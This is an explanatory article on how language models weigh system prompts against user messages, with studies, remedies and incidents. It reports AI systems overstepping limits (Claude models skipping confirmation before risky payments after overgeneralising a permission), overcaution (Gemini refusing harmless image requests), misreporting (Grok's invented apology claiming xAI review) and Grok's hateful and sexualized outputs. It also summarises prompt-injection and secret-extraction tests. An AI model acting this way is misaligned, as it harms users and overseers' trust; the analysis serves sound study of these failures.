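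Zeng then split the model's score for the first token of its reply into contributions from different parts of the prompt. The system prompt's demand contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of cases, while the majority's demand contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71%. Zeng concludes that models respond more consistently to social cues than to the formal ranking of system prompt over user. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the system prompt is farther from the reply than the user's message is, while the majority and minority demands were in the same message. The first token may also reveal little about a demand such as a word limit, because long and short replies can begin with the same word.

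Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested more realistic conflicts. They took 14 system prompts from OpenAI's store of custom chatbots and a similar site run by Hugging Face, edited them for clarity, and wrote 239 user messages that either fitted the prompt or conflicted with it. In one case, the prompt describes an assistant that writes only sales emails, and the user wants an email asking Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, for help canceling a subscription. GPT-4o declined, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email. GPT-4o also judged the responses, and its verdicts matched the researchers' on 94% of a sample of 134.

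Three of their other tests also bear on the hierarchy. In the distractor test, the conversation contains 5 to 20 worked examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, which may draw the model away from its instructions. In the rules test, users try to make the model break the rules of a game or a security task. In the access code test, the model must grant access to anyone who gives a secret code and to nobody else, and must not reveal the code. The percentages of cases passed were:

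| Model | Realistic prompts | Distractors | Rules | Access code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 83.3 | 81.5 | 93.5 | 84.7 |
| GPT-4o | 65.3 | 54.6 | 91.7 | 85.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.4 | 48.2 | 80.2 | 71.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.9 | 69.0 | 56.6 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3 | 61.9 | 54.9 | 55.5 |

The first column includes both conflicts and ordinary requests, so it is not a pure measure of the hierarchy. About half of its cases also added a list of banned words to the prompt, which made the test considerably harder.

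OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, did far better than GPT-4o in the first two columns but no better on the access code. Mu and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model more with finding the relevant instruction in a long text than with choosing between two instructions. DeepSeek R1 also reasons, but its format puts the system prompt at the start of the conversation with no marker to identify it. Mu and colleagues infer that its developers did not prioritize obedience to system prompts.

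Giving the system prompt higher authority doesn't guarantee that models will follow it more closely than the user's message. Mu and colleagues gave models precise, non-conflicting requirements, either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message. GPT-4o met all the requirements in 78.1% of cases when they were in the system prompt and 84.3% when they were in the user's message. Most of the other models they compared also did better when the requirements were in the user's message, although Gemini 1.5 Pro did about equally well in both positions.

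In an April 2026 study, Yang and colleagues tested only two small open models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. On tasks with strict rules about the form of the answer, Qwen scored 88.4 out of 100 when it received only the instruction it was supposed to follow, but 33.5 when a lower-ranking instruction contradicted that one. Llama fell from 79.6 to 13.8. Under an ordinary system prompt, most of the untrained versions fell below 15% accuracy when the user repeated the contradictory demand in a second message.

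A low score in this study doesn't always mean that the model chose the wrong instruction. On a task that used the messaging program Slack, Llama scored 92 with the target instruction alone and zero when other text contradicted that instruction. But Llama also scored zero when the other text agreed with the instruction, so adding text was enough to make it fail, even without a conflict.

None of these studies covers the commercial models of late 2026. Current models probably do better than these figures suggest, since o3-mini was already well ahead of GPT-4o in early 2025, but the studies don't measure how much better. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledged when it released the October 2026 revision of the Spec that its models do not yet fully reflect it.

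### Training on conflicts

The usual remedy is to train the model on examples of conflicts in which the response follows the right party. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way on synthetic conflicts. According to Zeng, the model became better at following the intended order and at resisting prompt injection, in which someone tries to take control of a model by planting instructions in the text it reads. Wallace and colleagues gave few details of their data, which made their work hard for others to build on.

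Mu and colleagues published their data and method. They collected 1,850 system prompts and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet list the testable rules in each one. For every prompt, it then wrote roughly five user messages that fit the rules and five that conflicted with them. One prompt creates Carlos the Duck, who lives in Baltimore's harbor and may answer only in quacks and descriptions of his actions. Asking the duck his name fits the rules, while commanding him to speak English conflicts with them. The researchers included messages that fit the rules so that a model trained on the data wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

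GPT-4o answered all the messages, and Mu and colleagues trained the new model to imitate these answers, along with other conversation data. For a second stage of training, they paired about 10,000 of GPT-4o's answers with bad ones. To get each bad answer, they generated three replies with a weaker model, Mistral 7B, and kept the worst. Training on such pairs, a method called direct preference optimization, makes the good answer more probable relative to the bad one.

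| Llama 3.1 8B | Realistic prompts | Distractors | Rules | Access code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 47.3 | 61.9 | 54.9 | 55.5 |
| Good examples only | 50.6 | 29.2 | 78.7 | 77.1 |
| Pairs only | 72.0 | 83.3 | 58.0 | 46.9 |
| Both | 66.9 | 81.0 | 83.2 | 78.5 |

Each stage helped with different tests. The good examples included more than 12,000 cases of attempted prompt injection, which probably explains the improvement on the rules and the access code. The pairs, which had no such cases, helped with realistic prompts and distractors. After both stages, the small model did better than GPT-4o mini on all these tests, although OpenAI had trained GPT-4o mini on the hierarchy. GPT-4o both wrote the good answers and judged the realistic cases, so it may have favored a model trained to write as it does. Any such bias can't explain the gains on the rules and the access code, because a program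 scored those tests.

Yang and colleagues applied a similar method to 43,380 pairs, about 70% of them involving conflicts. On the strict-form tasks with conflicts, Qwen's score rose from 33.5 to 47.6 and Llama's from 13.8 to 41.9. When identifying a text's language despite a contradictory instruction, Qwen improved from 4.5 to 70.7. But when the other instructions agreed with the task, Llama's score for identifying languages fell from 95.4 to 47.9. Training on everyday conflicts also did not help Qwen resist deliberate attempts to take it over, where its score fell slightly, from 13.1 to 9.8.

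They also tried resolving conflicts before the model writes anything. A program splits the text into single instructions, a model marks the pairs that contradict each other, and a solver picks the compatible set with the greatest total weight. Instructions at each level weigh far more than those at the levels below. In the French example, the weights might be 10,000 for the system prompt's instruction, 100 for each of the customer's two, and 1 for the product data. Keeping French, the question and the product data totals 10,101, compared with 201 for English, the question and the data. The model then receives only the chosen instructions and a note about those left out.

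This procedure raised Qwen's score on the Slack task with conflicts from 1 to 77, but just asking Qwen to reason step by step raised it to 80. On the strict-form tasks with conflicts, the solver made almost no difference in a single exchange (33.8 against 33.5).

### Classifier-free guidance

Another remedy, classifier-free guidance, leaves the weights alone and changes how the program picks each token. The program runs the model twice, once with the system prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference. Mu and colleagues use this formula:

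log p̂(w) = log p(w | without) + γ · [log p(w | with) − log p(w | without)]

Here w is a possible next token, p(w | with) and p(w | without) are its probabilities in the two runs, and p̂(w) is its new score. The program rescales the scores so that they add up to one. At γ = 1 the formula gives the ordinary probabilities with the system prompt, and larger values of γ amplify the prompt's effect.

Suppose the reply to the customer can open only with "Oui" or "Yes". The system prompt raises the probability of "Oui" from 5% to 40%, so the reply still usually opens with "Yes", as the customer demanded. The prompt has multiplied the odds of "Oui" by about 12.7, from 5/95 to 40/60. Guidance raises that factor to the power γ. At γ = 1.5, the factor becomes about 45 and the probability of "Oui" rises to 70%. At γ = 2, the probability reaches 89%.

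The method needs a safeguard against very unlikely tokens. If a nonsensical token had a probability of one in a million without the prompt and one in ten thousand with it, guidance would greatly increase its odds. Mu and colleagues therefore exclude any token whose probability with the prompt is below a tenth of the most likely token's. In the example the cutoff is 6%, so "Oui" passes. If the prompt had raised "Oui" to only 8%, "Yes" would have 92% and the cutoff would be 9.2%, so guidance would exclude "Oui" and make the French reply impossible. The method can therefore strengthen an instruction only if it already has a noticeable effect.

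Guidance raised the score of the released version of Llama 3.1 8B from 63.3% to 78.8% on distractors and from 51.9% to 57.7% on realistic prompts. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Mu and colleagues report the best result from several guidance strengths for each test. The gains were at most about three percentage points on the version they had already trained. Guidance also roughly doubles the computing needed for each token, and it requires the model's full list of probabilities, which developers who rent a model over the internet often can't get.

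### Limits outside the prompt

These remedies make obedience more likely but don't guarantee it. A language model learns from examples to give the system prompt priority, so that priority can fail by accident or because someone makes it fail. Mu and colleagues note that people often compare it to privilege in computing, where a program blocks an ordinary user from an administrator's files, but developers don't program the system prompt's priority into the model.

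An attacker can also keep trying. If a prompt withstands 99.9% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 63%. Blocking every attack in a test doesn't rule out a later success. Mu and colleagues tested their trained models on simple office tasks in which some tool outputs contained planted instructions. The attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B as released and never against the fully trained version. The percentages are consistent with 330 attempts, and a true success rate of up to about 0.9% could still produce no successes in that many.

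A security boundary has to hold whatever the model writes, so it must be in the program around the model. Suppose the shop's chatbot can place orders. If the model supplies the price, a customer who persuades it to sell a kettle for one dollar will be charged one dollar. If the ordering program takes the price from the catalogue instead, the model may still promise a lower price, but the order won't use it. The program can also cap refunds and fetch order records only for the logged-in account, whatever name the model supplies.

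OpenAI's *Model Spec* of October 2025 includes a version of this idea for models that carry out long tasks. It proposes a record of which tools the model may use, how much it may spend and when it must stop, in a format the surrounding platform can enforce. It compares this to the principle of least privilege in software security, which gives each program only the access it needs. It also warns against limits so narrow that users must confirm every trivial step, since users may get used to approving everything.

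Besides using permissions to control what a model does, the shop can run an output check on each reply before the customer sees it. A language detector could catch English replies and have the model try again in French. Banned words are even easier to catch because a few lines of code can find all of them, although models in the study by Mu and colleagues had trouble obeying lists of banned words.

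Checks that require interpretation can miss replies that break a rule and flag replies that don't. Suppose 1% of 10,000 replies break a rule, and a check catches 95% of those but also flags 2% of the good replies. It stops 95 bad replies, misses five and holds back 198 good ones, so about two thirds of the replies it flags are fine.

Code can't easily enforce a rule such as "do not give travel advice", so developers still need the prompt for many limits. Hazan and colleagues point out that providers can't train such limits into a model in advance, because what counts as misuse depends on the product. Across 14 open models, they found a correlation of only 0.1 between how well a model kept to limits in the system prompt and how well it resisted requests for generally harmful content. Fourteen models are too few to exclude a moderate relationship, but some models performed very differently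 on the two tests. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, did well at refusing harmful content and very poorly at keeping to the prompt's limits. A developer therefore can't assume that a model with a good safety score will also follow the developer's own rules.

Secrets should stay out of the prompt. In the access code test, GPT-4o revealed the code in nine of 105 attempts to extract it. The model can't reveal the code if a program compares the customer's code with the stored one and gives the model only the result.

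## Instructions that apply more widely than intended

The shop's chatbot recommended burn cream for a scalded hand because its system prompt included the line "Recommend only products that we sell". That line is part of every conversation, whether the customer is choosing a kettle, reporting an injury, requesting a refund or asking about the opening hours.

Small effects on unrelated conversations can add up. Suppose the shop has 10,000 conversations a day, 500 of them complaints, and adds a line to improve its replies to complaints. If the line also changes 5% of the other 9,500 conversations, it affects 475 a day that nobody meant to change, almost as many as there are complaints. The author may not notice, because people tend to test a new line on the kind of conversation they wrote it for.

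### Intended scope and actual scope

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, define this fault for the notes that AI agents keep between sessions, and the definition also fits system prompts. Let I be the set of conversations the author had in mind, W the set that the wording covers, and A the set in which the model acts on the instruction. A is the instruction's scope. The instruction applies too widely if there is a conversation x for which

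x ∈ A and x ∉ I

When a model applies an instruction to a case its writer didn't intend, the wording is at fault if it covers that case, because the model did what the text says. The burn cream is an example, since the instruction makes no exception for injuries. If the wording doesn't cover the case, the model applied the instruction beyond its wording. Disobedience is a different fault, in which the wording covers a case but the model doesn't apply the instruction, as when the chatbot recommends a rival's coffee grinder.

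Liang and colleagues tested how widely models apply a permission. Claude models did small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, and when a model asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. In a new session, the models were then given a high-stakes task, such as making a large payment to an unverified account. With no record of the chore, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check in under 1% of runs. With the transcript, they skipped it in 10% to 60% of runs, depending on the model and the task. The transcript made clear that the user's instruction was about the chore, so the models were overgeneralizing.

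The rates were higher still, at 35% to 81%, when the model had a note it had written to itself after the chore. In one such note, the model wrote that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions" but left out the setting. On a five-level scale, 93% of 599 notes were broader than what the user had said. People who write system prompts can make the same mistake by writing a general rule against a problem they saw in one kind of conversation. However, the breadth of a note did not consistently predict how often the model acted unsafely, so reading an instruction is not enough to tell how widely a model will apply it.

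An instruction that a chatbot ignores needs a different fix from one that it applies too widely. Developers may repeat an ignored instruction or put it in capitals, but emphasizing an overly broad one also strengthens it in conversations where it shouldn't apply. *Anthropic explicitly recommends reducing imperative enforcement language for newer models* (2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation, which says that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more to the system prompt than earlier models did. Phrases such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" may therefore make them use a tool too often, even if the same wording barely worked on an older model.

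An instruction's scope can also be too narrow. According to *Claude prompting best practices*, a summary of Anthropic's advice, Claude Opus 4.7 does not silently generalize instructions, so a developer who wants a format in every section has to ask for it in every section. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* also lists literal instruction following as a point to know about Claude Sonnet 5. A more literal model should be less likely to apply instructions beyond their wording, but it will still apply an overly broad instruction everywhere the wording covers.

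### Grok in July 2025

Users of the social network X can tag Grok's account in a thread and get a public reply. On July 8, 2025, the account posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Some replies contained Nazi references that nobody had asked for, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

xAI published an explanation late on July 11. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, it said, an update to code "upstream" of the bot had unexpectedly brought in a set of deprecated instructions, meaning ones that were no longer supposed to be in use. The update was live for 16 hours, which puts its end at about 3 p.m. in California on July 8. The company froze the account that evening, but users could still talk to Grok privately, as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist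 content* reports.

To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, in which a tester removes part of a prompt and measures again. It blamed three lines:

- one describing the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
- one telling it to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response
- one telling it to "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" and not to repeat what the post already contained

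In most threads these lines would do little harm. If people are joking about a football match, a bot that matches their tone writes a similar joke. In a thread full of antisemitic posts, the same instruction calls for an antisemitic reply. xAI said the line about tone had led the bot to put consistency with earlier posts ahead of answering responsibly or refusing, and that the lines made it reinforce leanings users had already triggered, including hate speech in the same thread. The bot's replies also become part of the thread, so a hateful reply would have given it another hateful post to match when someone tagged it again.

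The instruction hierarchy doesn't prevent this. It ranks users' posts below the system prompt, but here the system prompt itself instructed the model to take its tone from the posts. A model that followed the hierarchy perfectly could still have copied them, unless a higher-ranking rule or its training stopped it.

Elon Musk gave a somewhat different explanation on July 9, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". He was describing a model that gives in to manipulation, while xAI later described one that followed its developer's instructions. Neither explanation fully accounts for the unprompted Nazi references. The lines about giving offense and being engaging may have contributed to those, but xAI didn't quantify each line's effect.

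xAI also said the update was "independent of the underlying language model", in the text that iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces. That is plausible in the sense that the company did not retrain the model that night. It does not follow that the model's training was irrelevant. The programmer Ian Bicking objected, before xAI's explanation came out, that a small change to the system prompt can't push other companies' models into Nazism, and that xAI's approach to safety must have been looser. The three lines may well have needed a model on which they could have this effect.

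xAI's published prompts did not show outsiders what had caused Grok's outburst. On the morning of July 8, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported a new published instruction to treat viewpoints from the media as biased. Two days later, in *14 posts tagged "grok"*, the independent researcher Simon Willison guessed that this line and the one permitting politically incorrect claims had caused the outburst. He corrected himself after xAI's statement, noting that the lines it blamed had never appeared in the published prompts. The Grok 4 prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025) still contains the line about politically incorrect claims, so xAI evidently did not consider it too dangerous to keep.

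To fix the problem, xAI removed the deprecated code, restructured the system and promised to publish the bot's new prompt. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that the revised prompts told Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values", avoid simply echoing consensus views, and assume bias in the media and on X. These instructions are also general, so how widely they apply depends on how the model interprets them in each conversation.

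### What the bot said about itself

xAI posted its explanation from the Grok account, the same one that publishes the bot's replies, which makes the two easy to confuse. After the fix, the bot told one user that "MechaHitler was a bug-induced nightmare we've exterminated" and another that deprecated code had turned it into "an unwitting echo for extremist posts". Those sentences came from the language model in answer to users' messages. The model has no memory of an engineering investigation, and by then xAI's explanation was public, so it may simply have been repeating the company's account. The bot's replies therefore add no evidence about the cause.

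The same confusion arose six months later, when Grok produced sexualized images of real people. In a widely quoted apology for an image of two young girls, Grok said xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues". Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) found that Grok had written the apology at a user's request, while xAI had said nothing. In *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, Ashley St. Clair, who sued over images of herself, told PBS that Grok had promised to stop making them and then produced more.

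Grok still mirrored users a year after the July 2025 incident. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), simulated users revealed their political identity while asking chatbots about abortion, then asked a question about gun control. Only Grok's answers to the gun control question mirrored the user's identity. The audit also found that Grok's behavior had changed between two releases but could not establish why, so the mirroring may come from training, a prompt or both.

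### Gemini's images in February 2024

Google's Gemini app had a similar problem with pictures. In February 2024 it began generating images of people with the Imagen 2 model. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) recounts that users soon circulated pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complained that the app refused to depict white people. Google switched off the feature on February 22, about three weeks after its launch.

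The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the aim in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). People all over the world use the app, so someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see a range of people. Someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that. Google's tuning for variety "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless requests because it mistook them for sensitive ones.

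The false historical images are a clear case of an instruction applied too widely. Variety fills in what the user left open in a request such as "a doctor", but in "a German soldier in 1943" the date and country already determine much of what the picture should show. The refusals came instead from caution about sensitive subjects, which also extended to requests that did not call for it.

It is less clear whether a written instruction caused the false images. Many people suspected at the time that the app was rewriting requests before they reached Imagen 2, for example by adding words for different ethnic groups to "a German soldier in 1943". A chat app that calls a separate image model could do this without the user seeing it. Raghavan neither confirmed nor denied this in his post, writing only that Google had "tuned" the feature. That could mean further training, instructions to the chat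 model, or both. Michigan Public (2024) took it to mean fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples.

Google could have settled whether prompt rewriting contributed to Gemini's false images by publishing the text that Imagen 2 received. Any ethnic terms in it that the user had not typed would show that the prompt had been rewritten. If the text matched the user's words, the cause lay in the image model. Without that record, Gemini is an example of a sensible default going wrong outside the cases its designers had in mind, but not a proven failure of a system prompt.

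Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the company would improve its launch process and testing, and update its product guidelines.

### Grok's rules and the images of early 2026

From late December 2025, users of X flooded Grok with requests to alter photos of real women and children, for example by putting them in bikinis. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported estimates that the bot had publicly posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women.

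In *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*, Ashley Belanger of Ars Technica connected the images with xAI's published safety rules, which she wrote told Grok to "assume good intent" when users request images of young women. The rules do contain the quoted words, but applying them to image requests is her interpretation. In a copy of the rules that the GitHub user pre63 (2025) posted as *Safety Instructions*, the line is a general instruction not to make "worst-case assumptions without evidence". Its two examples are that the words "teenage" and "girl" do not necessarily mean someone is underage, and that AI-generated invoices are not necessarily fraudulent. The same rules forbid helping to create child sexual abuse material, including fictional depictions.

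The line could still have affected images. The prompt that comes after the rules says Grok can edit images on request, and the assumption of good intent is not limited to text. An interpretation of "girl" that makes sense in a question about a novel is much riskier when the model is editing a photograph. The line may plausibly have applied more widely than intended, but nobody outside xAI has shown that it did. The copy is of a general Grok 4 prompt, and the image bot on X may not have received the same text.

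Alex Georges of the AI company AetherLab, whom Belanger interviewed, called the assumption of good intent "silly" because users can easily disguise what they want. He also argued that an image model can turn an innocent request, such as one for a girl model taking swimming lessons, into a harmful picture because of associations in its training data. A better rule about intent would not prevent that. Georges acknowledged that he was making assumptions about how xAI's checks work, and Riana Pfefferkorn, whom PBS interviewed, said she couldn't see Grok's internal safety systems.

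Most of the reported images showed adult women, so how the model reads "teenage" and "girl" matters little in those cases. Two other features of the rules seem more relevant. The list of forbidden activities does not mention sexualized images of real adults, and another line tells the model not to "enforce additional content policies". But it is again unclear whether the instructions caused the outputs. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) says the company both trains and instructs its models to refuse requests that show clear criminal intent, so separating the effects of training and instructions would require a test that changes one and keeps the other fixed.

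Later measurements show that safeguards had some effect, but not which ones. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that around half of a sample of 20,000 images the bot made around New Year showed people in minimal attire. By mid-January the share was below 10%, although Grok's own website and app still allowed far more explicit images. xAI could have achieved this with a new prompt, a filter on requests or outputs, or limits on who could use the feature. The rules may have contributed to the images, but their causal role remains unknown, because a bad prompt is poor proof of what caused a particular output. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI safe requires more than constraining its instructions* similarly warns against treating a good prompt as proof that a system is safe.

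### Three ways to narrow an instruction

Suppose the shop's prompt contains a milder version of the line that xAI blamed: "Match the customer's tone." The author wants the chatbot to be relaxed with relaxed customers. The line also covers customers who make racist jokes or shout about a broken kettle. The shop could rewrite it in three ways:

- With a condition: "If the customer is chatting casually, match their tone."
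- With an exception: "Match the customer's tone, unless the message is hateful or abusive."
- With its reason: "Match the customer's tone, so that they feel at ease with us."

The condition stops the chatbot from shouting back, provided the model can tell when a customer is chatting casually. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) studied how three small open models carry out such rules, using "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". They copied activations from other runs into a run where the condition was true. At certain middle layers, activations from a run where the condition was false almost always switched the answer. Activations from a run where the condition was true but the two animals had swapped places in the rule did not change the answer. Those layers therefore carry the result of the test, and the model picks the word afterwards.

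If a model misjudges whether a rule's condition is met, it follows the wrong part of the rule. The models in that study were right at least 92% of the time, but they were checking a number, which is much easier to check than a mood. If the rule is to joke when the customer is casual, a customer who writes "lol just boiled my hand" may get a joke when they need first aid. A customer who casually makes a racist joke may also get a joke in reply.

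Models also tend to treat text as relevant when it isn't. *MisleadQA* (2026) asked models whether a piece of context applied to a question. They answered correctly at least 96% of the time when the context applied, but only 62% of the time when it didn't, even though that context stated its scope explicitly. The test used background information, not system prompts, but it suggests that clearly stating when an instruction applies will not always stop a model from applying it elsewhere.

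xAI used a condition to fix another fault in July 2025. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. The company added a rule for any query "interested in your own identity, behavior, or preferences", telling the model to distrust outside sources and avoid searching. That suits the question about a surname. But a user who asks what Grok posted on July 8 is also asking about its behavior, and for that question news reports are a much better source than the model's own knowledge.

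The exception deals with the racist joke and keeps the line active everywhere else, but the author has to think of every case. This one omits the scalded hand, and a customer who writes cheerfully about a relative's funeral may get a cheerful reply. Google had the same difficulty with Gemini, where the exceptions to variety would include historical settings, named people and any request that specifies ethnicity. An exception can also apply too widely. If a customer swears about a kettle that caught fire, the model could classify the message as abusive and refuse to help, even though the complaint may be serious.

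Giving the reason for an instruction, as Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* recommends, helps the model handle cases that the author did not foresee. A model that knows the shop wants customers to feel at ease can work out that someone with a burn would not want a joke. But giving the reason leaves more to the model's judgment, and it can lead the model to respond badly. A racist customer might feel most at ease with a racist chatbot. The model might also agree with a customer's mistaken idea about electrical safety, because correcting people makes them uncomfortable. And a customer can use the reason to argue for a discount, by saying that it would put them more at ease.

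The shop can combine the three. For example, it can ask for a relaxed tone in casual conversations so that customers feel welcome, and a plain tone whenever someone is hurt, upset or hateful. The longer wording covers more cases, but it gives the model more to judge and more rules to follow.

Another option is to restrict the instruction to part of the reply, as in "Match the customer's tone in your greeting, then answer plainly." A mistake then affects one sentence instead of the whole answer. However, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) report in *ScopeIF* that models still have more trouble with rules for particular parts of a reply than with rules for all of it. After training on about 17,000 part-specific instructions, two small Qwen models matched or outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the difficulty comes at least partly from how models are trained.

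The shop can also have the application insert the line only in conversations that need it, so that the chat model doesn't have to decide when it applies. A customer who opens the "report an injury" page would then get a chatbot whose prompt never mentions tone. This works well when a button or page shows whether the line is needed. It is less reliable when a program has to guess from the text, as memory systems do when they choose which notes about a user to insert. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested four such systems with questions that had nothing to do with the user's stored interests. The systems still retrieved many notes, and the models used them. On a scale where 100 means no unnecessary personal references, GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 without memory, when it had nothing personal to mention, and between 38 and 78 with memory, depending on the system.

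## Instructions that conflict or lower the quality of work

An instruction with the right scope can still conflict with another. Suppose the shop's prompt includes "Keep every answer under 60 words" and "Explain the safety features of every appliance you recommend". Each is sensible alone, but if a customer asks for five kettles with different safety features, the model can't explain them all in under 60 words and has to break one of the instructions. The instruction hierarchy doesn't determine which, because both come from the developer and have the same rank.

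### Clashes inside one prompt

*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) defines a hard conflict as two instructions that no reply can satisfy together. In a soft conflict, a reply could satisfy both instructions but would be difficult to write, as when it must have at least 300 words and never repeat one. The shop's two instructions are in soft conflict when there are two kettles, but the conflict becomes hard when there are twenty.

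Instructions are more likely to conflict as a prompt grows, because the number of pairs of instructions grows faster than the number of instructions. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, drew rules at random from a pool of 36, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. A program then discarded every set that no text could satisfy, which removed about 32% of the sets of four rules and 98% of the sets of twelve. Four rules form six pairs and twelve form 66, so these rates are roughly what one would expect if 6% of pairs were incompatible. Most instructions in a real prompt are looser than these rules and should conflict less often, but the number of pairs grows in the same way.

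Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, looked for conflicts in the system prompt of Claude Code, which was then 1,490 lines long. Mason divided it into 56 blocks, compared those on the same subject, and found 21 problems. Thirteen were cases of a rule repeated in slightly different words, which can lead to conflicts if someone edits one copy and forgets the others. Four were direct contradictions about TodoWrite, a tool for keeping a task list. The general instructions said "ALWAYS use" it, while the instructions for saving finished code said "NEVER use" it. Mason infers that different teams wrote these parts, or that one team wrote them at different times.

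A person would probably read the ban as an exception to the general rule, and a model may do the same. *Imperative Interference* (2026) points out that Mason analyzed only the text, not how the model responds to it. The contradictions are real, but Mason did not show that they harmed anyone's work.

Mason also asked a series of language models to read the prompts of Claude Code and two rival products and note anything interesting. They produced 152 findings for 27 cents. In an October 2026 correction, Mason acknowledged there was no record of a person checking each finding, so they are best treated as leads. At least one was sound, since Google later patched a symptom of a data loss problem that the models had found in its Gemini CLI.

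OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* includes a contradictory prompt for a clinic's scheduling assistant. The model must not book an appointment without the patient's recorded consent, but it must also give urgent cases the earliest slot "without contacting" the patient. OpenAI changed the second instruction to "after informing" the patient. This is an improvement, but the model could inform a patient without getting their consent, so the corrected prompt is still somewhat ambiguous.

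Better models don't necessarily handle conflicting instructions better. According to OpenAI, contradictions can do more damage to GPT-5 than to other models, because it uses reasoning tokens trying to reconcile the instructions instead of picking one at random. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill file can make GPT-6 Astra stop work early. Anthropic says Claude can generally work out what the user wants despite conflicting instructions, but has to think harder.

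### How many instructions a model can follow

Even instructions that don't conflict become harder to follow together as their number grows. If a model follows each of seven rules 90% of the time, and its failures are independent, it follows all seven in 48% of its replies. With 20 rules, it follows all of them in 12%.

Vasileva tested 15 models with up to 12 compatible rules, using a program to check every answer. The best model, GPT-5.5, followed every rule in fewer than half its answers once there were seven rules. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three rules or fewer. Across all the models, the average success rate for a single rule was 71% when it was the only rule and 41% when it was one of eight. The models followed all eight rules in 5.7% of answers.

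Failures on different rules were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067. Vasileva concludes that the decline comes from the number of rules rather than from interference between particular ones. However, the program had already removed incompatible combinations from the sets tested, so the finding doesn't show that clashes are harmless in an ordinary prompt. Having the model plan its answer first did not help. Letting it correct its answer, or taking the best of five attempts, let it handle only one or two more rules.

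In Eliav's experiment with essay rules, the share of essays that broke no rule fell to almost nothing by 80 rules, whatever the layout:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
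| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Eliav's measure is strict because an essay that breaks one of 80 rules counts the same as one that breaks them all. It suits a prompt in which every line matters, such as a list of legal requirements.

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, measured the share of instructions that models followed. They asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list of 10 to 500 words. With 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. The top reasoning models were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined. Others declined steadily from the start, and the weakest dropped quickly to between 7% and 15%. With long lists, most errors were omissions. Models were more likely to omit words from the end of the list, especially when it had 150 to 200 words.

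Those results are out of date. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI applications, repeated the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list. At 5,000 words, GPT-5.5 still included 99% of them, while Claude Opus 4.7 included about half. GPT-5.5's share dipped once, at 4,000 words.

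The same model, GPT-5.5, failed to satisfy seven of Vasileva's rules in most of its answers. Scoring explains part of the difference, since a model that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still misses 50. The kind of rule matters too. A model can include a required word anywhere in a report and has nothing more to track, but it has to keep count of paragraphs until the end to produce an exact number. In Vasileva's test, compliance with rules about structure fell about twice as fast with each added rule as compliance with rules about words. Arize acknowledges that its test measures only whether words are included, so the test is weak support for the company's advice that prompts can now be extremely detailed.

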